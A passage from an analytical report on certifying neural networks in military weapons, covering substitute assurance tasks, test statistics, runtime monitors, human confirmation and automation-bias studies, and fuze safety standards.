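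Both networks pass and would have identical coverage reports, but in the third scene, the cool-weather network would let the launcher fire with a person behind it. The networks differ only in v₂, and coverage does not measure weights.

Code coverage is even less informative for a larger network, because adding a million weights makes the same few loops run more times and may not change the number of decisions in the code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* cites an earlier finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage of a network. It says developers can meet the aviation standard's structural coverage objectives for machine learning but calls the results generally unrepresentative.

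Inspection has a similar problem. In the small network, an analyst might notice that v₂ is zero and ask why. Among millions of weights, a zero means very little, and no clue list describes a dangerous combination of weights. Analysts also cannot complete the task of verifying that every variable has a predefined behavior, because nobody defined what any particular weight should do.

Inspecting the training code is more useful. A mistake there, such as attaching labels to the wrong pictures, could spoil the weights without leaving any trace in the weapon's own software. The guide tells developers to plan for validating the tools they use to develop safety-significant software, which on a natural reading includes a training program. Nagy and Sivapragasam list how much rigor training code needs as an open question.

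### When the tasks cannot be finished

In civil aviation, developers can still follow much of the process for neural networks, at least for moderately critical functions. *Runway Sign Classifier* applies DO-178C's level C, the third of its five levels. Of the 23 objectives it analyzes, it meets 14 directly, meets four more by testing the network model in place of the final executable code, and justifies the other five through the design of the surrounding system. The analysis leaves out planning, configuration management and quality assurance, which machine learning hardly affects. But level C requires only statement coverage, and DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A, so the result provides little evidence about the hardest tasks for a weapon function with an index of 1.

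For such a function, Nagy and Sivapragasam's doubts about completing every task seem justified, but a weapon program could still appear to complete them by inspecting the arithmetic, reporting 100 percent MC/DC and marking both tasks as done. A review board should not accept this as level 1 evidence. The guide defines level of rigor as the work needed for sufficient confidence that a function will perform as required, and these reports don't provide that confidence because they would be the same for a safe network and a dangerous one. A code analysis that ignores the weights also omits most of what the standard counts as software.

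If the board takes this view, the tasks are incomplete and the automatic High risk applies. According to the Department of Defense handbook, non-nuclear programs historically failed to call for code analysis because of the time and money it required. A program manager with ordinary code can still go back and pay for the analysis, but the handbook's methods cannot produce a useful reading of a network's weights, however much the program spends. The manager of a system with a network can redesign it to give the network less control, persuade the acquirer and the boards to accept substitute tasks, or ask the appropriate authority to accept the risk.

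Local rules determine how high in the chain of command that request goes. At the Air Force test center AEDC, the commander can accept a High risk without consulting anyone outside the center, and higher safety offices learn of it within five working days. The center must review the risk every year and whenever the system changes, so retraining a network would send the decision back to the commander each time.

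A new contract should also reopen the question of whether an accepted risk is still acceptable. The first edition of the guide did not allow a program to carry an accepted risk over as the starting point for its next contract. Since 2017, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities have asked only for a reassessment. Engineers can use the reassessment to finish the missing analysis of handwritten code, but for a neural network they may have nothing new to offer except more test results and its service record.

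## Proposed substitute tasks for trained networks

If code-level analysis reveals little about a network, a program must give its review board some other reason for confidence. Engineers in the Navy, the Army and industry have proposed substitute tasks, mostly involving training data and measured performance. Bruce Nagy, one of the Navy engineers who analyzed the package-delivering robots, developed the most detailed list from the same research for the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity.

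Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, calls training data the "Achilles heel" of anyone buying an AI system. Buyers had no official guidance on how much data a developer needed, or on whether simulated data could replace recordings from real operations. Nagy blames problems with training data for repeated work, cost overruns and delays.

### Nagy's fourteen tasks

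Nagy divides development into five stages: requirements (1), architecture (2), algorithm design (3), algorithm code (4), and test and evaluation (5). Nagy's slides of the same title (2022) assign each task to one or more of them:

| Task | Stages | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the function is an "AI Type" | 1 | A recorded score for approximated and sampled data |
| 2. Justify using AI | 1 | Reasons why conventional code would not do |
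| 3. Justify the function's autonomy | 1 | Reasons why a person or ordinary software cannot check it |
| 4. Discuss good practice in AI development | 1, 2, 5 | Answers about data, noise and oversight, turned into requirements |
| 5. Training Set Alignment Test | 1, 2, 4 | A score out of 10 for how well the data match the program's priorities |
| 6. Source to Attribute Ratios | 1, 2, 4 | The share of training examples that contain the most important information |
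| 7. Discuss how the dataset was made | 1, 2, 4 | An account of the data's origin and limits |
| 8. k-fold variation | 1, 5 | Randomly chosen test data that developers have not seen |
| 9. Missing and sparse data tables | 1, 3, 5 | Planned and actual amounts of data, and success rates with incomplete input |
| 10. Confusion matrix | 3, 5 | Counts of which categories the network mistakes for which |
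| 11. ROC or precision-recall analysis | 3, 4, 5 | A curve showing how errors change with the decision threshold |
| 12. Bias and variance | 3 | A comparison of errors on training data and on new data |
| 13. Subsystem hazard analysis format | 3, 4, 5 | A record of how the function could contribute to hazards |
| 14. Discuss good practice in algorithm development | 3, 4, 5 | Reasons for the main design choices |

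The alignment test in task 5 compares two rankings of attributes for each category the software has to recognize. Experts first rank the attributes by how much they should matter. The developers then rank them by how often they occur in the training set. In the robot scenario, which had 17 attributes, the match between the two rankings for one category scored 8.3. Nagy considers a perfect match unrealistic but suggests that it might be reasonable to expect a score above 5, or even 7.5.

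Task 6 uses two ratios for each category. One is the share of attributes that are primary, and the other is the share of training examples that contain primary attributes. If 6 of 17 attributes are primary and 7,000 of 10,000 examples contain them, the ratios are 0.35 and 0.7. The developers plot this pair on a grid with green, yellow and red zones. A pair in the green zone requires evidence about the data and the success rate. A pair in the yellow zone also requires a justification of how the software will handle the unexpected, and one in the red zone requires all of this plus a plan for supervising the software in operation.

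The tables in task 9 deal with gaps in the input. If a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, the software rejects the figure and the speed is "missing". A working radar produces "sparse" data when there is nothing to detect. Nagy wants the program to decide in advance how many training examples should have such gaps and how often the software should still be right. For the launcher's camera network, the program might specify how many pictures should show a person half hidden by smoke.

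Nagy also defines five levels of confidence. Level 1 uses all fourteen tasks at all five stages, and level 5 uses only the first four tasks. Level 2 keeps every task but omits the algorithm code stage, much as MIL-STD-882E drops code analysis at an index of 2. In Nagy's process, however, developers produce the training set and calculate its actual ratios during that stage. Read literally, level 2 would let a program set targets for its data in tasks 5 and 6 and never measure the finished data against them.

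The list gives reviewers specific things to ask for, which they otherwise lack, but several of the tasks are discussions with no pass mark. Even for the numerical tasks, the program still chooses the zones and acceptable scores. Nagy developed the tasks on a mock-up and does not compare the failure rates of systems built with and without them. Nagy also concedes that a network is not trained for surprises, that war always brings some, and that nobody can predict how the network will respond to one.

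### The AI development plan

A contractor normally delivers only the documents that the contract requires. American defense contracts list these in a Contract Data Requirements List, or CDRL, which often includes a software development plan. Such plans have no common structure, and several military standards for software documents have been introduced and later discontinued. Nagy therefore recommends that the CDRL list a separate AI development plan made up of five documents.

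An AI justification report covers tasks 1 to 3, a best practices report covers task 4, and the measurement report contains the results of tasks 5 to 7. A test readiness report explains how the program will choose and protect its test data. The missing and sparse data tables complete the plan, and a government engineer can compare the numbers promised in them with a second set that the developer fills in as the work proceeds.

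The most useful part is probably the rule that someone must set aside a random selection of the data for testing before any developer uses it, because a network can do well on pictures its developers have already used to improve it. If real recordings are scarce, Nagy suggests using them all for testing and synthetic data for training. The paper proposes a blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared record, to document who has had access.

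Tasks 10 to 14 are outside the plan. A program whose contract required only the plan would receive the reasons for using a network and a description of its data. It would have to ask separately for the confusion matrix and the subsystem hazard analysis, where a reviewer would look for the dangerous mistakes.

### Proposals from the Pentagon, the Army and industry

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test systems during development. It covers datasets, the models trained on them, and the systems that contain those models. It treats rule-based AI as ordinary software. The guidebook starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in input can alter the output, and the output depends on the training data in complex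 ways, so testers cannot easily generalize from the cases they have run.

The department's remedies include involving testers from the start of development and using mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. Testers should also check that each requirement is testable in practice as well as in principle. This advice would help a program produce better evidence, but it does not specify how much evidence a safety board should demand. The department left more detailed discussion of safety engineering, and of how to accredit data and models, for editions after the first release.

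The Army's Armaments Center has focused on adapting the existing safety process. In *Armaments Center Analysis of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Impacts*, Schumeg (2022) wrote that level of rigor "requires adaptation" for AI development and listed new tasks, metrics and a criticality index as work to be done. In another set of slides, Schumeg says that a dataset must be complete and certified before training begins. This sequence is stricter than Nagy's because a failed check would stop developers before they had a trained network to defend. However, developers often discover what is missing from their data only by training a network and studying its mistakes.

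Devoid and Middendorf (2024), in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, propose a process that their company, A-P-T Research, designed to fit inside an ordinary safety program. It begins by defining the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work. The engineers then choose a level of rigor, which determines the depth of four analyses:

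- how the learned component affects the rest of the system
- whether the training data and the system's limits match the operating domain
- where the data came from, and whether they are good enough and plentiful enough
- whether the model is too simple or too complicated for its task, and how it handles hazardous input

A further assessment looks for wrong outputs that could cause a mishap. The engineers then improve the data or add controls on the output, test the changes, and repeat the process. Devoid and Middendorf argue that a normal software safety program is not enough for learned components, partly because software engineers may not know how to judge training data. Their process is easier to fit into MIL-STD-882E than Nagy's list, but it is less specific because it does not list tasks for each level of rigor. The paper gives no example of the process finding a hazard in a weapon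 or drone.

Some researchers would organize the evidence around claims instead of tasks. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for American defense AI in which the program states what must be true of the system and supports each claim with evidence. In *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024) combine Nagy's tasks with AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument about a learned component, and ask whether weak rigor would undermine the argument. Unlike a checklist, this arrangement would show a board why each task matters.

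### Evidence from the training data

Reviewers can check coverage by listing the conditions a network will meet and counting the pictures for each combination. Suppose the launcher program lists four seasons, three levels of light, four postures and three distances. A set of 10,000 pictures would then average about 69 for each of the 144 combinations. Reviewers might find 600 pictures of standing men on summer afternoons and none of anyone kneeling in snow at dusk. The developers can add the missing pictures, but counting will not help reviewers find a condition that nobody listed, such as snow camouflage.

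Werner describes one Army contractor that measures data quality in six ways. The measures cover how consistently the data represent the same fact, how many values are present, how accurate the inputs and labels are, how many samples are unique, and how evenly the samples are divided among the categories. Duplicates are a particular danger because a picture that appears in both the training and test sets makes the network look better than it is.

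A second person can check a random sample of the labels. If all 300 labels in a sample are correct, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, but a set of 100,000 pictures could still contain nearly 1,000 wrong labels. The wrong labels may also be concentrated in one kind of picture. If tired labelers marked most of the crouching figures at night as equipment, the network would learn to ignore crouching people, and a sample of 300 might contain none of those pictures.

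Synthetic images can supply rare scenes cheaply, and their labels are correct by construction. Their main weakness is a lack of realism. Nagy reports that unrealistic background noise in synthetic data is a leading cause of poor performance in the field. Mutuel, whose Army safety office is rewriting its software rules for AI, lists the independence of training and testing models among the office's safety concerns. If one simulator makes both the training and the test images, a network that has learned the simulator's version of smoke will pass the test but may fail in real smoke.

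All these checks examine the training data. The score of 8.3 in Nagy's example shows that the data contained the attributes the experts thought important, but the network could still have learned to rely on something else.

### Evidence from the model

The simplest test of a trained model is to run it on unseen pictures and sort its mistakes by type in a confusion matrix, because overall accuracy hides which kind of mistake it makes. Suppose two versions of the launcher network each examine 1,000 pictures. The first misses five people and raises five false alarms, for an accuracy of 99 percent. The second misses one person and raises 40 false alarms, for an accuracy of 95.9 percent. The second is clearly safer, since a false alarm only delays a launch.

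Werner describes a "safety score" that weights each kind of result. If a missed person counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the first network has a penalty of 505 and the second only 140. Someone has to choose the weight, however, and a commander under rocket attack might reasonably object to a network that blocks 4 percent of launches for no reason.

Robustness tests measure how far an input can change before the network's answer changes. Testers add blur, dust or small changes in brightness, or search for a change that causes an error. The two small networks from the previous section show the limits of these tests. Both compare the brightness of a spot behind the launcher (x) with that of the ground (y) and block firing at a score above 0.2. For the person on cool ground, where x was 0.8 and y was 0.3, both would still block firing if each value changed by less than 0.15.

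For the person on hot ground, where x was 0.4 and y was 0.9, the cool-weather network would still wrongly allow firing even if each value changed by 0.35. This makes its wrong answer more robust than its right one. A robustness test is therefore useful only for pictures whose correct label the testers know, and a stable answer in one scene is little evidence of how the network will perform in a different scene.

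Formal verification goes further and proves a statement about every input in a defined range. Suppose the requirement is to block firing whenever x and y differ by more than 0.2. The network trained with desert pictures has the score:

s = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

The score is x − y if x is greater than y, and y − x if y is greater. It always equals the difference between them, so the network meets the requirement for every possible pair of values. The cool-weather network lacks the second term, so a verification tool would report the hot-ground scene as a counterexample. The proof uses the weights, which code inspection and MC/DC could not usefully examine, and it did not require an enormous number of trials.

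Each unit can be either zero or positive, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. Verification tools save time by ruling out large groups of cases together. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one such tool, Reluplex, to check aircraft collision avoidance networks of 300 units each. They proved several safety properties and found an input that violated another. The Department of Defense notes that vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters.

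Network size is one obstacle to formal verification, and the lack of a written definition of correct behavior is another. The collision-avoidance networks took a few inputs, such as distance and speed, so engineers could define a safe answer in writing. A camera network has no such definition of a person, so a proof usually covers only a narrower claim, for example that no small change to one particular picture will alter the result. Formal verification looks most promising for small learned functions with physical inputs, such as one that adjusts a missile's speed, and least promising for the recognition functions that developers most want to build from data.

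Every test has to use the version of the network that will go into the weapon. Developers often "prune" a network, removing weights so it will run on a small processor, and Mutuel lists limits on pruning as another safety concern. Tests of the original network would not show which rare objects the pruned one had stopped recognizing.

### Evidence from the assembled system

In simulation, testers can test the complete system in thousands of situations that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. They can repeat a launch with a loader walking behind the tube at many speeds and angles, and include the camera's delay and the hatch sensor. They then run live trials to check whether the simulation left out anything important. A live trial may reveal that exhaust from the previous rocket coats the lens, which a picture test would not have covered.

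Some recent robot research shows why such trials need a separate safety criterion. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes robot skills such as stacking bowls and hanging up a mug. To pass, a skill had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 trials and have no safety aborts. The skill met the success requirement in 12 of the main development attempts, but five of those 12 failed because they had one to four aborts. Those five had success rates of 95 to 97 percent, so a reviewer who saw only the success rates would have missed the aborts.

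Practicing on more situations, the obvious remedy, helped the developers find rare failures but did not guarantee that they could remove them. With 128 layouts available during development, an abort rate of 3 percent should produce about four aborts in each version, enough for the developers to notice and work on. Three further attempts still had eight, five and three aborts in their final 100 trials.

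### How many trials are enough

The 3/p rule from earlier sections also works in reverse. After n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the exact values for 20 and 50 trials, and the others follow from the same formula:

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
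|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 percent |
| 50 | 5.8 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Three million live trials would take about 164 years at 50 a day. Other industries set even lower limits on failure. According to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), each key aircraft component must fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show that any software, learned or handwritten, meets such a limit.

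Small safety trials can easily mislead. In the robot research, a skill that aborts on average once in 100 trials has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 trials without an abort. If its developers could repeat the test until it passed, it would have about a 75 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A board should therefore ask how many times a program has run its final test, as well as what its best result was.

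A good system may also fail the test. A network with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the permitted rate, would still have a 78 percent chance of at least one failure in three million trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends planning for the risk of rejecting a good system as well as the risk of accepting a bad one. To give this network a 90 percent chance of passing while keeping the same confidence, testers would need about 25.5 million trials, rather than the minimum of three million in the table, and could allow up to 17 failures.

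### Why trials from the wrong conditions prove less

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions in which the weapon will be used. Suppose testers film 30 people walking behind the launcher, take 100 frames from each film, and find that the network misses nobody. The frames from each film are not independent, because they show the same person in the same light. Counting all 3,000 frames as independent trials would put the upper bound on the miss rate just below 0.1 percent, while counting only the 30 films puts it at 9.5 percent.

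*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on vehicle laser sensors, counts independent units, each of which may be a single frame or a whole recording. It applies the limit separately to each condition, so a 1 percent limit needs at least 299 failure-free units in fog and another 299 in rain. Any failure raises these numbers. Showing that a sensor misses its target is much easier, because a few recordings with many mistakes can be enough.

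The mixture of conditions matters just as much. Suppose testers collect 3,000 truly independent pictures in summer and the network misses nobody, but 10 percent of launches will take place in snow. The test limits the miss rate in summer to 0.1 percent and says nothing about snow, where the network might miss everyone. The highest overall miss rate consistent with the evidence is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

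So 3,000 perfect trials show only that the network misses fewer than about one person in ten. Another million summer pictures would hardly change that figure, while 300 pictures in snow would reduce it to about 0.2 percent. Devoid and Middendorf similarly warn about using a measured success rate as a probability in a risk assessment, because even a slight departure from the operating domain can change the rate significantly.

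*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* addresses this by describing how likely each operating condition is and choosing test cases to match. It recommends generating tests by simulation, because existing test cases often do not follow the right distribution and labeled data are slow to collect. This could work well for a delivery robot whose owner has years of weather and traffic records. In war, however, the enemy influences how often each condition occurs. An opponent who learns that a network fails in smoke will use smoke, and the failure rate in smoke then matters more than the average failure rate.

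Systems that combine several images have the same problem. The worked example in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* requires an aviation system to detect a sign with a probability of at least 0.9998 and treats successive images as independent. A system might take five images and need three correct ones. If the mistakes are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 2.7 percent of images and still meet the requirement. If dirt on the lens causes the same mistake in all five, the extra images don't help, and the network must miss the sign in no more than 0.02 percent of images.

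### Whether any board has accepted a substitute

There is no public record of a US review board accepting Nagy's tasks, or any other set, as equivalent to the highest level of rigor. The Ordnance Safety & Security Activity chairs the Navy board and paid for Nagy's research, but the paper has a disclaimer that it does not represent Navy policy. Green described the tasks in 2023, when the level of rigor for AI in the draft MIL-STD-882F was unfinished. A board may have accepted substitutes for a particular weapon without it being publicly known, since a board's findings and a program's tailored task table are not normally public.

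The technical argument is a stronger reason to doubt equivalence than the lack of an official decision. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that when the permitted failure rate is very low, testing must be combined with a thorough understanding of how the system works. Code analysis supplies some of that understanding for ordinary software. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning at present and call proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They recommend using simpler, better understood systems to guard the learned component.

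They accept that a guard may itself need a network to see its surroundings, so networks still need to be made more reliable. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) is similarly cautious. It proposes extending conventional methods, which may go "some way" toward closing the gap between autonomous AI and other safety-critical systems.

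While its policy develops, NASA recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. A weapon program can try something similar by putting substitute tasks in its tailored table and asking the board to agree to them before development starts. The substitutes would be easiest to defend for a small, formally verifiable network with physical inputs. For a camera network with an index of 1, the program could complete all fourteen tasks and still have no evidence that the failure rate is close to one in a million.

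## Limiting what a learned function can do on its own

If nobody can show that a network is reliable enough, the most common way to work around the rating problem is to design the weapon so that a mistake by the network cannot cause a mishap by itself. Ordinary software, another sensor or a person must confirm the network's output before the weapon does anything dangerous, which moves the network to a less critical control category. The safeguard then takes on much of the safety-critical role, but engineers can analyze it line by line if it is a short piece of conventional code.

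### What the Pentagon's precepts ask for

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) sets out 36 principles: nine for program managers, 12 for operators and 15 for designers. They are recommendations, but a program that departs from one should record its engineering reasons, and the appropriate authority should approve any added risk.

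Several precepts apply directly to autonomous functions. A weapon should select and attack only targets that an authorized person has defined in advance. Where feasible, the operator should be able to abort the mission through a route separate from the AI software. Newly learned behavior should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The design should have at least two independent safety features, each able on its own to prevent an unwanted launch or arming.

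For AI functions, the guide introduces the "deterministic checkpoint", where a person or verified ordinary software reviews what the function plans to do and can stop it. The guide also recommends limiting how long the function may run, where it may operate and how it may move the vehicle. Where no person can supervise the function, checkpoints should enforce these limits. The Department of Defense acknowledges that such measures reduce the risk of mishaps but do not fully prevent them.

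Some of the guide's definitions make human control weaker than it first appears. A "control entity", which MIL-STD-882E leaves undefined, can be a person or software. Software may consent to firing if an operator has set or verified the criteria beforehand. An operator can also count as "in the loop" by approving a set of targets before launch. Someone who approves "armored vehicles inside this square" cannot catch the network mistaking a farm truck for a tank, because the approval comes before the network has classified anything.

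### Boundaries, second opinions and monitors

The loitering munition from the discussion of ratings uses a network that detects armored vehicles. Its designers could store the corners of a permitted area and an expiry time in conventional code. Before each dive, the code would check that time has not run out and that the target is inside the area. Checking only the munition's position is not enough, because a munition near the edge can detect vehicles outside. If the estimated position could be wrong by 100 meters, the code should use an area 100 meters smaller on every side.

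These limits take little effort to add and are easy to verify, and they protect everyone outside the area as long as the munition measures its position correctly. An enemy who sends it false satellite signals could defeat them unless it has another means of navigation. The limits also don't protect an ambulance inside the area.

To protect the ambulance, the designers could require a second sensor, such as one that detects the heat pattern of a tank's engine, to confirm the network's targets. They could also forbid attacks close to any reported friendly position. But requiring confirmation also rejects some real targets. If the network and the heat sensor each recognize 90 percent of tanks, and their misses are unrelated, only 81 percent of tanks will pass both checks.

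Designers have to decide what the weapon does when its checks disagree. In air defense, holding fire is not always the safe choice, because a delay can kill the people the weapon is supposed to protect. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists the risk that an AI chooses the wrong action because another AI aid disagrees with it, and the threat gets through.

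A monitor watches the learned function while it runs and intervenes if something looks abnormal. The guide's example is ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, in which a safety monitor hands control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function when the complex one exceeds its limits. The monitor should be separate from the software it watches. On one ground vehicle in the guide, the checks that prevent a rollover run on a different processor from the autonomous navigation.

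Monitors are good at catching black images, frozen frames and impossible speeds, but unfamiliar objects are harder to catch. The guide suggests setting confidence limits for a learned model and referring any prediction outside them to a person. However, a confident mistake, such as a high score for the soldier in snow camouflage, would fall within those limits. A monitor that instead compares each image with the training data needs its own statistical evidence, which reintroduces some of the problem it was meant to solve.

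An abort also has to leave the weapon in a safe condition. The guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat switched to its preset "safe" state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A munition in a dive would need somewhere harmless to go and enough time to get there, so a monitor that detects the mistake half a second before impact offers little protection.

### Two checks that fail together

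Suppose the network has mistaken a bus for a tank, and two checks stand between that mistake and an attack. Each misses one such error in a hundred. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, which looks like an excellent result for two mediocre checks. But both might fail for the same reason, such as fog or a decoy. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let c be the chance that a shared cause defeats both checks at once, and q the chance that each misses the error when no shared cause is present. The chance that the error gets through is then:

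P = c + (1 − c) × q²

Each check still misses one error in a hundred overall in every row below. Only the share of misses with a common cause changes:

| Share of each check's misses that have a common cause | Errors that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 900 |
| 50 percent | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

An overlap of 1 percent doubles the number of errors that get through, and if the overlap is complete, the second check stops no additional errors.

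Fog can do this kind of damage even if it does not defeat both checks every time. Suppose fog is present for 2 percent of the errors, and each check misses 40 percent of errors in fog and 0.2 percent in clear air. Each check still misses about one error in a hundred overall. Even if the checks fail independently of each other in fog, both will miss about one in 310 of all errors.

Decoys are worse, because the enemy chooses how often they appear. An inflatable tank that fools one network will probably also fool a second network that uses the same camera, and perhaps an operator watching the same video. A heat sensor may do better, since an inflatable tank has no hot engine unless someone has added a heater. So a check that relies on different physics is generally more useful than another piece of software. The precepts guide says designers should minimize common-cause failures that lead to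 High or Serious risks, and that an abort command may need its own pathway.

By the 3/p rule, testers would need about 30,000 errors, with none passing both checks, to show directly that the combined miss rate is below one in 10,000. Detecting dependence between the checks takes far fewer. Testers can collect errors that the first check missed and count how many the second also misses. If the checks are independent, the second should miss about one in a hundred. If it misses 30 in a hundred, the program should stop multiplying the two miss rates.

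### How well people catch the network's mistakes

Human confirmation is the easiest safeguard for a program to add and one of the hardest to measure. Nagy and Miller recommended it as a way to reduce autonomy, but they call final approval authority "meaningless" if users do not know how well the algorithm performs in real conditions. They also write that it may not be possible in every system for a person to check what a vision network has identified, in which case the program may have to accept the risk.

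In the most relevant recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from a source described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, wrong AI advice led cadets to switch in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 18.2 percent for the public.

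This is the best evidence that human confirmation catches errors. If a network mistakes 5 percent of friendly vehicles for targets and an operator misses 8.3 percent of those mistakes, confirmation would reduce wrongful attacks from one friendly vehicle in 20 to about one in 240. That reduction is a strong reason to keep human confirmation.

The true benefit would probably be smaller, though. The 8.3 percent counts only cadets who abandoned a correct answer because of the advice. A cadet who had already made the same mistake would also have missed the error, and the cadets got only 77 percent of their practice pictures right. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a weapon operator may see a box labeled "tank" from the start. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, so telling operators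 that a network has passed its safety review could make them check it less.

Other experiments give much worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, little better than guessing. The task did not imitate real military procedure, and participants could not look at the images again. Still, it shows what may happen when an operator gets only a brief glimpse and confident advice from a machine.

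Experience reduces automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

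The largest military study found the opposite bias. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting aid. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the difference, and warns against relying too heavily on a single experiment.

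The Israeli result counts against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. It is less informative about safety, because a person can distrust AI in general and still approve the particular recommendation that is wrong. Rejecting good advice can also cause harm. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

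Evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation when hurried and another in which they relied on it less. Either way, hurried people have less time to look for evidence that the automation is wrong.

### When a person counts as an independent safeguard

A review board should not count an "approve" button alone as human confirmation. The operator needs more information than a cropped picture chosen by the network. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a system discards the alternatives and shows a commander a single "best" target, so the commander cannot notice if a discarded option was better.

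The operator also needs enough time and a practical way to refuse. Incentives may discourage refusal. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander who follows an AI and is wrong can claim to have used the most advanced tool available, while one who trusts intuition and is wrong may look reckless. If a unit questions every refusal but no approvals, its operators will soon approve everything.

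If these conditions hold, and a trial with planted errors shows that operators catch most of them, an assessor can reasonably count the operator as one independent safeguard. The program should use the miss rate from the trial, measured in situations where the network performs badly. Category 3 requires another check even when the operator is good.

### When the radio link is jammed

Human confirmation requires a working communications link, and in war the enemy will try to jam it. The Department of Defense recommends that an unmanned system go to a preset safe state if it unexpectedly loses contact for longer than a specified time. A drone might fly back to a known point and try to reconnect. It should not choose new targets that no person has approved, and any earlier approval should expire after a period that suits the mission.

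These rules make sense for safety, but they also prevent attacks on real targets. Suppose 100 munitions each find a real tank, jamming prevents confirmation for 60 of them, and the heat sensor agrees in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Only 36 attack, compared with 90 if confirmation were not required. The other safeguards can also stop a valid attack, since a target can drive out of the permitted area and smoke can make a monitor abort. But these checks run on board, so they still work without a link.

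Commanders will therefore want a mode in which the munition attacks without confirmation when jamming cuts off the operator. The precepts guide allows for "flexible autonomy", which lets people switch autonomous behavior on or off after deployment, but the program must assess its safety-significant functions for every combination of settings, so the rating from the confirmed mode does not carry over. For the unconfirmed mode, the program has to show that the onboard checks alone justify the less critical category. If they do not, the network returns to category 1 with an index of 1, and the program must do the code-level analysis that the confirmation step was meant to avoid.

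## Fuze safety logic and the exclusion of learned components

A neural network normally does not control the fuze, even in a munition that attacks without confirmation. The fuze sets off the warhead at the right moment, and its safe-and-arm device keeps a firing signal from reaching the warhead too soon. The fuze is armed once the intended launch conditions have removed every block.

American fuzes must meet the safety and arming requirements of MIL-STD-1316, the Department of Defense's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017). NATO's counterpart is AOP-4187, which belongs to STANAG 4187, an agreement NATO promulgated in June 2022. According to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), the 2017 edition of the American standard, revision F, was still the latest in August 2026, although work on revision G had started.

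### What a fuze must prevent

A fuze may spend years in storage, travel by truck and ship, and be dropped before anyone fires it. If it armed during that time, it would endanger everyone who handles it. The Army engineer Redington (2024) writes in *Proving Fuze Safety* that most fuze safety requirements were "paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians". Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent launch conditions before a fuze could arm.

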